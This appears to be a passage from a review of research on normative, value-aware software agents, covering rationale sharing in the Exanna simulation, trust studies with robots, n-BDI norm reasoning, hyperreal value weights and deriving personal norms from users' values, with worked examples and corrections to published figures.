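If the payoffs are added, Bella's agent gets 0.05 for not wearing a mask: 0.3 for freedom, 0 for health, and −0.25 for being in an office. It gets −0.05 for wearing one. The agent learns such differences from experience, and here it doesn't wear a mask.

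The rule behind this choice has three conditions: there is no risk, the agent prefers not to wear a mask, and the agent is with a colleague. Before sending the rule as a rationale, the agent removes any private fact that relates neither to its own values nor to the observer's. It keeps the condition about risk because risk relates to health, but removes its preference because that relates to freedom, which is not the main value of either agent. The remaining rationale is that there is no risk and the two are colleagues.

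Alice's agent takes the statement about risk as true and updates its beliefs. It then finds its own rules for such a situation and notes the best action under each. If any of those actions is going without a mask, it accepts the rationale, and Bella's agent earns 0.5 points. Otherwise, it rejects the rationale, and Bella's agent loses 0.5 points. This loss would bring the total for going without a mask to −0.45, and after enough rejections Bella's agent would learn to wear one.

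The selection rule does less than it first appears to, because an Exanna agent withholds facts only from agents that share its main value. If Bella's agent cared mainly about freedom and Alice's about health, risk would relate to one agent's value and the preference to the other's, so the rationale would include both. When the agents' main values differ, an Exanna agent gives the same reason as a Share-Rules agent, even though a well-chosen reason would be most useful then.

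### What changed, and why

Tzeng and colleagues ran the main version of each society, in which every agent cares about a single value, ten times for 30,000 steps. They measured the share of rationales accepted, the payoff agents received ("social experience", from −3 to 3), the share of private information withheld, and how far agents departed from their own goals ("flexibility"). The effect size is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the comparison society's results. By convention, 0.8 or more is large.

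| Measure | Share-All | Share-Rules | Exanna | Effect size against Share-All | Effect size against Share-Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rationales accepted | 58.5% | 58.2% | 60.4% | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| Social experience | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 1.8 | 3.1 |
| Privacy | 0 | 0.00001 | 0.25 | infinite | 11,897 |
| Flexibility | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 1.6 | 2.9 |

The effect sizes for acceptance in this table are recalculated because *Value-Based Rationales Improve Social Experience* gives 1.8 and 3.1, which are the figures for social experience and do not fit the averages for acceptance. The p-values for acceptance have the same problem. With ten runs per society, they should be about 0.04 and 0.007, not below 0.001. The difference in flexibility between Exanna and Share-All was not statistically significant.

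Even the corrected effect sizes make the gains look bigger than they are. Repeated runs of the same program give very similar results, so even a slight difference produces a large effect size. Exanna agents had only about two more rationales accepted in every hundred. That figure includes rationales from agents that followed the norm for the place, so it does not show how often others accepted a violation.

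The clearest gain is in privacy, and it follows almost directly from the design. About half of all meetings are between agents with the same value. If an Exanna agent withholds one of two private facts at these meetings and nothing at others, it withholds a quarter of them on average, which is what Tzeng and colleagues measured. Withholding this information did not reduce acceptance. Share-All agents, which revealed the most, did no better than Share-Rules agents, so extra information does not seem to help.

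It is less clear that Exanna's reasons were more convincing. Tzeng and colleagues observed that Exanna agents at first received more negative sanctions than the others, and then learned to depart from their own goals. The freedom-loving agents changed most, with a flexibility of 0.09 compared with 0.06 in the other two societies. Their payoff from acting fell slightly, from 0.96 to 0.94, while observers of both types did better. All the norms that emerged call for masks, and one that emerged only among Exanna agents is to wear a mask with a colleague in the office even when one would rather not. At least part of the improvement therefore came from agents behaving in ways that others objected to less, and the study does not separate this from the effect of better reasons.

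The second set of runs, with mixed values, gave similar results. Other agents accepted 63.2% of Exanna agents' rationales, compared with 60.8% for Share-All and 59.5% for Share-Rules, though the difference from Share-All was no longer significant. Social experience was 0.65 for Exanna, 0.53 for Share-All and 0.52 for Share-Rules. Agents in all three societies departed from their goals about twice as often as before. Tzeng and colleagues explain that mixed values bring the payoffs of the two actions closer together, so it takes less pressure to change an agent's choice.

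In both sets of runs, the designers decided what each agent values and how it responds to a reason. An observer believes every fact it hears, so a lie about the risk would work as well as the truth. Agents also know one another's values, which people often have to guess. An observer accepts a rationale only if it might have done the same, so it can never disagree with a choice and still respect the reason for it. The simulation shows what follows from these assumptions, but only experiments with people can show whether they hold for people.

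### How people react

*The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement* reports three experiments with 3,596 people on robots that violate one norm to uphold another. It distinguishes an explanation, which tells people why the robot acted, from a justification, which also names the norms and values that the action upheld. Justifications reduced moral disapproval and restored trust more than explanations did, even among people who thought the robot had made the wrong choice, which supports giving reasons based on values. People seemed to blame the robot for the particular act while still crediting it with good judgement in general. Exanna's observers cannot react this way, since they can only accept or reject.

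The evidence on refusals, where a robot declines to do what someone asks, supports the same conclusion but is weaker. In *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025), 38 people played a firefighting game with a robot teammate that at one point declined to help. Half read only "I'm busy." The others learned that the robot had to help someone leave the building first. Trust, rated from 1 to 10, fell by a similar amount in both groups, from about 8 to 4.3 and 4.7. By the end of the game, it had recovered to 6.2 among those who got the short message and to 7.9 among those who got the reason.

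This suggests that giving a reason may do little to soften the first reaction but may help trust recover later. A simulated observer that reacts only once, right away, would miss such an effect. However, on a longer questionnaire given before and after the game, trust fell by almost the same amount in both groups (6.4 and 5.8 points), so the benefit may depend on how researchers measure trust. Zhu and Williams studied commands that a robot should refuse on moral grounds and also could not carry out. They recommend that the robot always mention the norm when it refuses, even though being unable to comply would be reason enough.

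Unlike these three studies, *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) chose reasons to match each listener's own values, though for advice rather than broken norms. The study measured the values of 121 people with a questionnaire based on Schwartz's theory, then showed them eight everyday dilemmas with replies from three AI advisors. The first advisor recommended the option that the person's values favoured and gave reasons based on those values. The second recommended the same option but gave reasons based on a competing value. The third appealed to the person's own values but recommended the opposite option. For example, it might tell someone who puts family first to take a promotion because the money will help them care for their children.

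When asked which advisor they would consult, people most often chose the third, in 40% of cases. A reason based on the listener's values can therefore make an unwelcome recommendation attractive. Exanna agents never attempt this, because they only leave facts out. But people may want to hear an argument without accepting its recommendation, and some may have wanted a second opinion. The preference also weakened when Park and colleagues asked which advisor people would use for new tasks, and no single advisor was consistently preferred. People declined to use any advisor in 12% of cases when the task was to give advice, and in 38% when it was to act on their behalf.

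## An agent that weighs society's norms against its user's values

In 2020 Jazon Szabo, Jose Such and Natalia Criado proposed adding an explicit representation of values to a BDI agent that already reasoned about norms, so that its actions would fit both society's norms and its user's values. They built on the n-BDI architecture. *Reasoning About Norms under Uncertainty in Dynamic Environments* (Criado, Argente and colleagues, 2014) presents that architecture, which was designed for agents that cannot be sure what is happening around them.

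An n-BDI agent keeps its information in separate stores, called contexts. Three hold its beliefs, desires and intentions, each with a number from 0 to 1 for how certain, wanted or firmly intended it is. A fourth holds the norms in force, and a fifth holds the norms that currently apply to a particular agent. Bridge rules connect the contexts by adding a new statement to one when certain statements hold in others. For example, if the agent believes that an expert has announced a norm, a bridge rule records the expert's opinion in the store of norms.

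### From a norm to an intention

Criado and colleagues illustrate the process with a firefighter agent in a burning building. A norm obliges firefighters to abort a rescue once it becomes too risky. The norm stays active until the fire is out and carries no sanction or reward.

The agent first decides how important the norm is. Three experts rate its importance at 0.75, 0.2 and 0.8. The agent considers an expert less reliable the further their rating is from the others, so it assigns them reliabilities of 0.7, 0.425 and 0.675. The average weighted by reliability is 0.64, compared with a plain average of 0.58. This weighting reduces the influence of a careless expert, but also that of an expert who is right when the others are wrong.

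Next the agent calculates how relevant the norm is to its current situation. It is certain that it is acting as a firefighter and 50% sure that the rescue is risky, so it multiplies 0.64 by 1 and by 0.5 to get a relevance of 0.32. If it later becomes 20% sure that the fire is out, it subtracts 0.2, and the relevance drops to 0.12.

The agent then compares the consequences of obeying with those of disobeying. Its willingness to comply is

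$$w = \frac{\sum_{F} p\,d}{\sum_{F} p} - \frac{\sum_{V} p\,d}{\sum_{V} p}$$

where $F$ contains the consequences of fulfilling the norm, $V$ contains those of violating it, $p$ is the probability of a consequence and $d$ is its desirability, from −1 to 1. Each fraction is an average in which likely consequences count for more. Aborting is certain to end the rescue, which the agent neither likes nor dislikes, and gives it a 50% chance of surviving, which it wants as much as possible. That makes 0.5 divided by 1.5, or 0.33. Carrying on gives a 25% chance of saving another victim, which the agent wants just as much, so the second average is 0.25 divided by 1.25, or 0.20. The difference is 0.13.

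This exceeds the compliance threshold, which Criado and colleagues set at 0.05 in the example, so a bridge rule creates a desire to abort. The desire has a strength of about 0.04, which is the relevance times the willingness. The agent has a plan for aborting, so it drops its intention to continue and leaves the building.

The threshold applies only to willingness. The experts' ratings and the level of risk affect how strong the desire is, but not whether the agent forms it. The norm makes the agent consider aborting, which it otherwise wouldn't do, but the agent obeys only because it wants to survive.

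### Brave and cowardly firefighters

Criado and colleagues tested the design in a simulated building where a new fire breaks out at every step. They compared three versions of an n-BDI firefighter with a firefighter that ignores the norm and another that follows a fixed rule, leaving whenever more than 31% of the squares around it are burning. The first n-BDI version wanted to save itself and the victims equally, the "coward" cared half as much about the victims, and the "brave" version cared half as much about itself.

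| Firefighter | Victims rescued | Firefighter survives | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the norm | 99.96% | 22.5% | 22.5% |
| Fixed rule | 81.0% | 79.2% | 63.1% |
| n-BDI, equal concern | 87.8% | 76.8% | 66.8% |
| n-BDI, coward | 84.2% | 79.8% | 66.2% |
| n-BDI, brave | 99.9% | 36.5% | 36.4% |

The first column gives the number of rescues relative to the average for a firefighter who ignores the norm. Overall success is the product of the first two columns.

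The best n-BDI agent beat the fixed rule by less than four percentage points. Criado and colleagues think the gap would widen with more than one firefighter. They had tuned both thresholds for the best result, so the comparison was fair. But the test involved a single norm, whose importance they fixed in advance, and the agent could always see whether the squares next to it were burning. The test therefore provides little evidence of how well n-BDI agents cope with disputed norms or unreliable perception, the problems they were designed to handle.

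The larger differences are between the n-BDI agents. All three have the same norm, yet the brave one survives less than half as often as the other two. The success measure gives the firefighter's survival the same weight as the rescue of all the victims, but someone who puts the victims first would prefer the brave agent.

### Adding the user's values

Desires already partly serve as values in this simulation, but the designer has to set them separately for every outcome. A value such as safety is relevant to many outcomes, including ones that no desire mentions. Szabo, Such and Criado added a context for values, called $V$, to the agent. It holds statements such as $promote(v, \gamma, x)$ and $demote(v, \gamma, x)$, which link a value $v$ to an outcome $\gamma$ with a number $x$ for the degree. They use some of Schwartz's ten values as examples. The same outcome can both promote and demote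 a value. Moving in with a relative, for instance, may protect an elderly person from falls but expose them to infections. The designer can add a constraint to rule this out where it makes no sense.

An invented example shows how such a store could change a decision. A clinic's norm requires a watch to send its wearer's location every evening. Sharing the location promotes safety by 0.3 and demotes privacy by 0.6. Suppose an outcome's desirability is the sum of these effects, each multiplied by the weight the wearer gives that value. For a wearer with weights of 0.8 for safety and 0.2 for privacy, sharing scores 0.24 − 0.12 = 0.12. For a wearer with the weights swapped, it scores 0.06 − 0.48 = −0.42. In n-BDI, withholding the location gets the negative of the score for sharing, so willingness to comply is 0.24 for the first wearer, whose watch sends the location, and −0.84 for the second,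 whose watch withholds it.

Now suppose the clinic punishes refusal by ending its service, which the second wearer rates at −1, the lowest possible score. The sanction is more than twice as bad for her as losing her privacy, so the watch should comply. Under the n-BDI formula it still refuses, because the formula averages the sanction with the benefit of withholding. Refusing therefore scores −0.29, which is better than the −0.42 for complying. If the formula added the consequences instead, refusing would score −0.58 and the watch would comply. An agent that weighs norms against values needs a different formula, or it will underrate sanctions whenever a violation also has benefits.

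### Choosing plans by which values have gone short

A user's priorities also change from day to day. *No Pizza for You* (Cranefield, Winikoff and colleagues, 2017) presents a way to choose plans that accounts for this, although its agent has no explicit norms. In the paper's example, a care robot has to get its user a meal. A goal-plan tree lists the plans for each goal and the subgoals within each plan, and the designer marks plans with their effects on four values: desire (what the user feels like eating), health, wealth and sustainability.

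Each value has a target and a current level, and the level falls over time if nothing promotes the value. The robot looks for the course of action that minimises

$$\sum_{v} sal(v,g) \times \left(\max\{T(v)-S(v),\,0\}\right)^2$$

where $T(v)$ is the target, $S(v)$ is the level and $sal(v,g)$ is how much the value matters for the goal $g$. Squaring makes a neglected value urgent. If all targets are 100, raising a value from 20 to 30 cuts the total by 1,500, while raising one from 80 to 90 cuts it by only 300. A value above its target adds nothing. The robot might therefore serve cake on a birthday and salad for the rest of the week without any change in what its user values.

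The robot evaluates the tree as a whole, because an early choice limits later ones. If it chooses pizza, it must also choose a provider and a way of getting there. Walking to the local shop offsets some of the pizza's harm to health. Cranefield and colleagues turn the tree into constraints and pass them to a standard solver, which solved this example in about a quarter of a second. They left larger problems for future work.

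In their first test, all four values matter equally, the targets are 100, and the levels are 110 for desire, 50 for health, 80 for wealth and 20 for sustainability. The last column applies the formula to the effects they give for each meal:

| Meal | Desire | Health | Wealth | Sustainability | Total to minimise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen meal | +10 | +10 | −7 | +15 | 6,554 |
| Toast | +5 | −10 | −1 | +20 | 7,641 |
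| Local pizza | +20 | −3 | −20 | +8.5 | 9,521 |
| Pizza from a multinational | +20 | −5 | −10 | −5 | 11,150 |

The frozen meal is easily the best choice by the printed formula, yet Cranefield and colleagues report that the solver chose the local pizza. The formula rates that pizza worse than serving nothing, which scores 9,300. Desire is already above its target, so pizza's main attraction adds no value. The program they ran probably differs from the printed formula. This doesn't undermine the idea that values become urgent when neglected, but the reported choices are poor evidence that the method picks sensible meals.

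### Values that no amount of convenience can outweigh

In both designs, a large enough gain in one value can make up for a loss in any other. That seems right for cost and comfort, but many people would not want a carer's robot to trade their safety for comfort. Argumentation based on a ranking of values avoids such trades, but it cannot balance lower values against higher ones. In 2022 Szabo, Such and Criado, joined by Sanjay Modgil, proposed a framework that allows both. Szabo told the UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe and Trusted Artificial Intelligence (*Paper by Jazon Szabo on 'Integrating Quantitative and Qualitative Reasoning for Value Alignment'*, 2022) that values can be "vague, imprecise and approximate" but can also require complex calculations, and that the aim was to handle both in one formalism.

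The framework extends the theory of grading, which studies how to combine judgements such as "good" and "poor", and introduces hyperreal numbers. These include the ordinary real numbers as well as infinitely large and infinitely small ones. For example, a hyperreal $\omega$ can be larger than every ordinary real number. Ordinary arithmetic still works on it, so $\omega + 1$ is larger than $\omega$, and $2\omega$ is larger still. The reciprocal $1/\omega$ is greater than zero but smaller than every ordinary positive fraction.

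The usual infinity sign would not work, because $\infty + 1$ and $2 \times \infty$ both equal $\infty$. As *Evaluating the Infinite* points out, a single infinite value makes all infinitely valuable things equal, so an agent using it could not distinguish one serious injury from two. Szabo and colleagues chose hyperreals over other systems with infinite numbers because of the transfer principle, by which a large class of statements about the real numbers also holds for hyperreals. One statement that does not transfer is that enough ones added together will exceed any given number. No finite number of ones adds up to $\omega$, so a value can outrank any amount of convenience.

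The following example is again invented. A watch has to decide what to do overnight for a wearer who gives safety a weight of $\omega$, convenience a weight of 1 and privacy a weight of 3:

| Plan | Safety | Convenience | Privacy | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off the heart monitor | 0 | 100 | 0 | $100$ |
| Monitor, and keep the readings on the watch | 1 | 0 | 0 | $\omega$ |
| Monitor, and send the doctor a summary | 1 | 10 | −2 | $\omega + 4$ |

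The watch would reject switching off the monitor even if doing so brought a million units of convenience. A large ordinary weight on safety would not ensure this, since 1,001 units of convenience would outweigh a safety weight of 1,000. The two plans that keep the monitor on are equally safe, so the other values decide between them. Sending the summary gains ten units of convenience and loses two units of privacy, which counts as a loss of six, so the watch sends it. If sending it lost four units of privacy, the watch would not share the readings.

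A strict ranking with safety at the top, then a weighted sum of the rest, would lead to the same choices here. Hyperreals are more flexible because they keep everything in a single total. Two values can both have infinite weights and still trade off against each other, say at $\omega$ and $2\omega$, and a third can outrank both with a weight of $\omega^2$. A value can also have zero weight if the agent is indifferent to it, or a negative weight if the agent opposes it.

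### What absolute priority costs

As in value-based argumentation, a slight gain in the top value can override everything else, and almost everything affects safety a little. If keeping the monitor on during a shower improves safety by a millionth of a unit, this is worth $0.000001\omega$, more than any amount of convenience. A one-in-a-million chance of an infinitely weighted benefit is also infinitely valuable. Lower values then matter only when two plans are exactly equal on safety, which is rare when scores are measured or estimated. In practice the watch would ignore comfort, cost and privacy, and errors in its safety estimates would determine most of its decisions.

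A designer could tell the agent to ignore effects below some minimum, such as a hundredth of a unit. But then a tiny difference in size near that minimum would determine whether an effect outweighs everything else or is ignored. Many small risks could also add up to a serious one without any of them reaching the minimum.

With hyperreal numbers, the designer can instead score a trivial effect on safety as infinitely small, such as $5/\omega$. Multiplying this by safety's weight of $\omega$ gives 5, so six units of convenience can justify a shower without monitoring. A strict ranking does not allow this. But someone must still decide which effects are trivial, which is as hard as choosing a minimum.

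Making the top value a hard constraint would be simpler, but it would leave the agent with no acceptable plan when every plan harms safety. With weighted totals of $-\omega$ and $-3\omega$, the agent can still rank a plan that does one unit of harm above a plan that does three.

### Norm-aware agents in practice

These designs need their own architecture, or at least an external solver. *Engineering norm-aware BDI agents* (Winikoff, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) shows how to get similar behaviour from existing agent languages without modifying them. Each norm becomes a goal with three plans: one that violates the norm, one that complies, and one for when the norm does not apply. The programmer then links this goal to the point in the agent's other plans where the norm matters.

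In their example, an agent travels to work by public transport, where passengers must have a ticket or pay a fine. The complying plan is to buy a ticket, and the violating plan is to do nothing. The programmer labels each plan with "valuings", properties that count for or against it, such as being fast or costing a certain amount. Morgan and Wyner found that the term hardly occurs outside work on BDI agents, and that some papers confuse valuings with preferences. Here the two are distinct, because the agent applies its preferences to the valuings when it chooses a plan. Preferences need not be numbers or rank every pair of plans, but they must not be circular.

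In this example, a ticket costs 1 and the expected fine counts as 1.5. The agent multiplies the ticket price by a factor that is lower the more it values paying for public services, and buys a ticket if the result is below 1.5. It therefore buys one if its factor is 0.5, but knowingly travels without one if its factor is 2. An agent with a factor of 1, which sees no special merit in supporting public transport, still buys a ticket to avoid the fine. The agent also considers these costs before deciding how to travel. If driving is cheap enough, knowing about the norm leads it to drive when it would otherwise have taken the train.

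This agent also uses absolute priority, preferring the faster option and considering cost only to break ties. Because it grades speed only as slow, medium or fast, ties are common and cost often decides. An agent that values sustainability moves sustainable options up one grade, which puts the train level with the car. Coarse grades thus let lower-priority values affect the choice, but a small difference in speed can change the result abruptly if it crosses the boundary between two grades. N-2APL, an earlier language for norm-aware agents, does not soften absolute priority in this way. Winikoff and colleagues describe it as always ranking one higher-priority item above any number of lower-priority ones.

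Labelling plans with valuings may also help agents explain themselves. Winikoff and Sidorenko's *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour* reports a survey which found that participants were particularly likely to prefer explanations that include valuings, and that explanations giving a single factor were too short. But an explanation that cites a value is accurate only if the agent's preferences take that value into account. Winikoff and colleagues list a loss of reputation among the consequences of travelling without a ticket, but the preference rules in their example compare only speed and cost, with adjustments for sustainability and public benefit. If an agent using those rules said it bought a ticket to protect its reputation, it would be citing a reason that played no part in its choice.

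Winikoff and colleagues ran the full example in Jason, a widely used agent language, and the agent bought a ticket, travelled without one or took the car according to its preferences. Adding a norm about discount cards required a new goal with four plans and small changes to the existing code. The method has trouble with norms that forbid a situation rather than an action, such as being on a train without a ticket, because ordinary BDI agents do not predict where a plan will lead. A programmer can often work around this by forbidding the action that leads to the situation, in this case boarding without a ticket. Programmers must also identify by hand where each norm matters, and the agent cannot adopt a new norm while it is running. The n-BDI firefighter could do so in 2014 if an expert told it about the norm.

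## Deriving personal norms from a user's values and situation

In *What should I do?*, Tielman, Jonker and van Riemsdijk (2018) compute norms from a user's values. They designed the method for behaviour support agents, which help people with things like taking medicine or eating healthily. By contrast, the n-BDI firefighter learns its norms from experts, and the commuter agent that buys train tickets gets them from its programmer.

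These norms are personal guides that apply to the user, not the agent. They describe what the user would ideally do, so that the agent can give suitable advice. Malle and colleagues would not call them norms, because no community demands behaviour such as leaving sunglasses at home. Tielman and colleagues accept that these norms are closer to personal preferences. Writing them as norms gives the agent explicit rules, which it can recompute when the user's values or situation change. *Collaborative filtering to capture AI user's preferences as norms* (2023) also treats a user's preferences as norms, but its norms govern the user's devices.

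### Actions, values and context

The model starts with an activity, such as preparing to drive, and the smaller actions that can be part of it. Some of these actions are necessary, like finding the car keys, and others are optional, like taking sunglasses. Each action has a positive or negative number for every value it affects. An action with no number for a value counts as having no effect on it.

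Contextual factors then adjust these numbers. In the paper's example, John has a bad back, so his agent encourages him not to carry things he doesn't need. Taking an umbrella scores −1 for health. One day John leaves it at home, gets caught in the rain and catches a cold. To prevent a repeat, the designer adds a contextual factor that raises this score by 3 when it rains. The score is then +2, so the agent tells John to take the umbrella.

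In Tielman and colleagues' model, context changes how an action affects a value, as when rain changes what using an umbrella does for John's health. In *Value-Based Rationales Improve Social Experience*, context changes how much weight an agent gives each value. For example, an agent might give health a weight of 0.6 and privacy 0.4 during a pandemic, and swap the weights in normal times. Changing the weights affects every decision that involves health or privacy. Tielman and colleagues' model would need a separate contextual factor for each action that the pandemic affects, but it can represent a change that affects only the use of umbrellas.

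### How the algorithm produces norms

A norm in this model has five parts: its type (obligation, permission or prohibition), the person it applies to, the activity, the part of the activity, and the set of circumstances in which it holds. If that set is empty, the norm is general.

The algorithm first makes every necessary part an obligation, whatever its effect on the user's values, because the activity is impossible without it. For each optional part $a$ in circumstances $C$, it then calculates a total:

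$$s(a,C) = \sum_{v} \left( n(a,v) + \sum_{c \in C} w(c,a,v) \right)$$

Here $n(a,v)$ is the usual effect of the part on the value $v$, and $w(c,a,v)$ is the adjustment for the circumstance $c$. A positive total gives an obligation, a negative total a prohibition, and a total of zero a permission. An optional action is therefore acceptable if its total is zero or more.

The algorithm begins with no special circumstances, then tries each circumstance alone, then pairs, and so on. It adds a more specific norm only if the total has a different sign from that of a less specific norm that would otherwise apply. When two norms conflict, the more specific one wins. An agent with a general ban on taking an umbrella and an obligation to take one in the rain therefore needs no third norm for dry weather.

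Tielman and colleagues give the example of a driver who values punctuality and safety. The numbers here are illustrative but produce the same norms as theirs. Taking sunglasses scores −1 for punctuality, because it takes a little time, and +1 for safety. Bright sun adds 3 to the safety score, and running late subtracts 2 from the punctuality score.

| Circumstances | Punctuality | Safety | Total | Taking sunglasses |
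|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | +1 | 0 | Permitted |
| Bright sun | −1 | +4 | +3 | Obligatory |
| Running late | −3 | +1 | −2 | Prohibited |
| Bright sun and running late | −3 | +4 | +1 | Obligatory |

With the obligation to find the car keys, this makes five norms. The last row is needed because a driver who is late in bright sun is subject to two equally specific norms that conflict, an obligation to take sunglasses because of the sun and a prohibition on taking them because of the lateness. The algorithm always supplies a norm for the combination in such cases, since the combined total cannot have the same sign as both of the conflicting norms.

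The formula printed in the 2018 paper contains a mistake. Read literally, it adds each contextual adjustment once for every value the action affects, instead of only for the value that the adjustment concerns. Suppose cycling to the station scores +2 for health and +2 for sustainability, and snow lowers the health score by 3. The total should be 1, which makes cycling obligatory. The printed formula also lowers the sustainability score by 3, so the total is −2 and cycling is prohibited, although Tielman and colleagues point out that snow does not make cycling less sustainable. The mistake does not change the result of the driving example, because the total before adjustments is zero and doubling the adjustments does not change their sign.

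The number of combinations also grows quickly. With ten possible circumstances, the algorithm has to consider 1,024 combinations for each optional part. But it can do this in advance, so the agent then only has to look up the norm that applies.

### Choosing between alternatives

*Deriving Norms from Actions, Values, and Context* (Tielman, Jonker and van Riemsdijk, 2019) extends the method to different ways of doing the same thing, such as two routes to the doctor. Because the user can choose only one option, the agent compares their totals. The option with the best total becomes an obligation and the others become prohibitions. If several options tie for best, all of them are permitted.

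In the paper's example, route A normally promotes safety by 2, but late at night this falls by 5, so the route demotes safety by 3. If route B promotes efficiency by 1 at any time, the user should take route A during the day and route B late at night.

This extension lets the agent evaluate the activity itself. In the 2018 version, someone who has been drinking and is preparing to drive still has an obligation to find their keys, because the model takes the decision to drive as given. In the 2019 version, driving can be one of several ways to get home, and a contextual factor for drinking can make driving the worst option.

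Under the rule for alternatives, however, an option can be prohibited just because another scores higher, whereas a prohibited part of an activity does more harm than good by the user's own values. If cycling to work scores 5 and walking scores 4.9, walking is prohibited even though it also serves the user's values. If every alternative has a negative total, the least harmful one is obligatory. In both cases, an agent that reported only the norm would mislead its user.

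The 2019 paper also sets four requirements. The agent should derive the norms without further input from the user, the norms should support the user's values as far as possible, the agent should be able to resolve any conflicts easily, and no norm should be redundant. A norm is redundant if following it would not change what the user does. For example, if the user already has to take route A, an obligation to take it in the rain adds nothing. Users could still change a norm by hand, and the agent would check the changed norm for conflicts with the others.

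### One scale for every value

The method assumes that effects on different values are commensurable, meaning they can be measured on a single scale. Tielman and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is not trivial. They also assume that the scale has a true zero, so an effect of 4 is twice an effect of 2, and that contextual factors work independently of one another.

The assumption that circumstances have independent effects is easy to question. An umbrella helps in the rain and does no harm on a windy day, but in rain and wind together it may turn inside out and be useless. Adding the separate adjustments for rain and wind doesn't account for this. A designer could define "rain with strong wind" as a separate circumstance, but would have to notice every such combination.

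The single scale is a deeper problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) distinguishes options that nobody can measure on a common scale from options that nobody can rank. Someone may know that one route is better without being able to say by how much. The method could perhaps work without a common scale, since Tielman and colleagues say its key point is to compare actions by how well they serve values, but it would then need another way to combine the effects of context. If the user can't rank the options at all, the comparison fails.

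Philosophers test for such cases by slightly improving one option. In an example from Joseph Raz, a person chooses between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist, and neither seems better. If the two were equally good, a slight improvement to the legal career would make it the better one, but it doesn't seem to. Some philosophers conclude that the careers cannot be ranked, while others think the case shows only that "better" is vague, or that two options can compare in ways other than better, worse or equal.

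*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) argues that agents which add up weighted objectives cannot recognise these cases, because every pair of totals is either equal or unequal. Taking the sunglasses usually totals zero, which the agent interprets as permission. If the driver keeps them nearer the door, so that taking them subtracts 0.9 for punctuality instead of 1, the total becomes 0.1 and taking them becomes an obligation, even though someone who was torn between punctuality and safety would probably still be torn.

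This hardly matters for sunglasses, where the driver can pick either option. But an agent that calculated a total of zero for telling a relative about a serious diagnosis would also report a permission, even though the user may need time to think. Permissions will be rare if the agent uses finely graded numbers, because few totals will be exactly zero.

Wang sketches a remedy in which the agent calculates several totals with slightly different weights and has a preference only if they all have the same sign. Suppose the agent gives punctuality a weight of 1 and tries weights of 0.8, 1 and 1.2 for safety. In ordinary conditions, the totals for taking sunglasses are −0.2, 0 and 0.2, so the agent treats the choice as hard. Keeping the sunglasses nearer the door changes the totals to −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which still differ in sign. In bright sun all three are positive, and when the driver is late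 all three are negative, so the agent can derive clear norms for those situations.

This fits Tielman and colleagues' method well, because the agent could keep the rest of the algorithm and add a fourth result for hard choices. Someone would still have to decide how far the weights may vary. If the weight for safety could be as low as 0.7, a driver who is late on a sunny day would also face a hard choice. Wang does not test the remedy and expects it to take more time and resources than using a single total.

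### What the norms leave out

The basic method treats all values as equally important. Tielman and colleagues suggest using a weighted sum to reflect the user's personal ranking of values, which would change the norms the agent needs. If the driver gives safety double weight, the total for taking sunglasses in ordinary conditions rises from 0 to 1. Taking them then becomes a general obligation, so the separate norm for bright sun is redundant. When the driver is running late, the total is −1, so taking them is still prohibited, and the agent still needs the norm for driving late in bright sun.

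The norms also don't show how strong each obligation or prohibition is. Tielman and colleagues note that a late driver may lose a minute by taking sunglasses anyway, but won't arrive at all without finding the keys. Totals of 1 and 100 both produce the same kind of obligation. If the user has time to meet only one, the norms don't show which matters more, although the agent calculated this when it derived them. Tielman and colleagues suggest adding priorities or sanctions.

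Finally, the model does not represent duties to other people. It can include sending a text message as an action, but not who receives it, so it cannot represent a promise to notify someone. It also cannot handle conflicts between norms set by different people, such as a parent and a child, which other models of supportive technology address.

### Getting the numbers from users

Neither paper tests the method with users, and both assume that the agent already has the information it needs. People who want help changing their behaviour are often not acting on their values, so an agent that estimates those values from their choices may misjudge them. Later studies by the same research group therefore looked at how an agent might ask users for this information.

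In *Linking actions to value categories*, Moonen and Tielman (2020) tested whether an agent can shorten the list of values it offers for each action. For each of 40 everyday actions, seven researchers familiar with values ranked the three of Schwartz's ten values most likely to motivate it. A first place earned 4 points, a second 2 and a third 1. Any value with at least 9 points went on the list for that action. The researchers largely agreed on some actions, such as protecting one's belongings, for which security got 24 of a possible 28 points. They agreed much less on spending time with friends, for which hedonism and stimulation led with 9 points each.

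Moonen and Tielman then asked people online which value would most likely underlie various actions, and analysed the answers of 135 of them. Those who chose from the shortened list answered significantly faster and found the task easier than those who saw all the values. Both groups said they could give the answer they wanted for most questions, with average ratings of 3.01 and 2.95 out of 4.

However, participants may not have noticed missing options, because none of them saw both lists. The experts' list for "work" includes achievement and self-direction but not security, which got 8 points, so someone who works mainly for a secure income would have to choose another value. A list based on what is typical works worst for unusual users, who most need a personal model. The study also recorded only which value lies behind an action, not how strongly the action promotes it.

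Berka, Balata and colleagues (2022), in *Misalignment in Semantic User Model Elicitation via Conversational Agents*, tried to build a fuller user model through conversation. Their agent asked visually impaired people (seven in a first study and eight in a second) about their journeys. Many in the first study did not understand what the agent meant by "values", or how an action could promote or demote one. Some named negative things, such as fear, as values. Others reversed the relationship, such as by naming a friend's company as a value that swimming promotes, when they probably meant that company makes swimming better.

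For the second study, Berka and colleagues simplified the model. The agent asked about routes instead of abstract "concretizations" and offered a fixed list of seven values. It also asked people to rate each value's importance from 1 to 10, which supplied the missing personal ranking. The average usability score rose from 38 to 60 out of 100, still only marginally acceptable. Speech recognition caused new mistakes, such as hearing "by foot" as "buy food", and users sometimes confirmed them.

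Berka and colleagues also found that when people list the parts of a journey, they usually name only the essential ones. The 2018 algorithm turns all of these into obligations without using the person's values. People would seldom mention optional parts like the sunglasses, so in practice values would affect the norms mainly through the comparison of routes. Even in that comparison, the agent learned only whether a route promotes or demotes a value, not by how much, and it did not ask about contextual factors.

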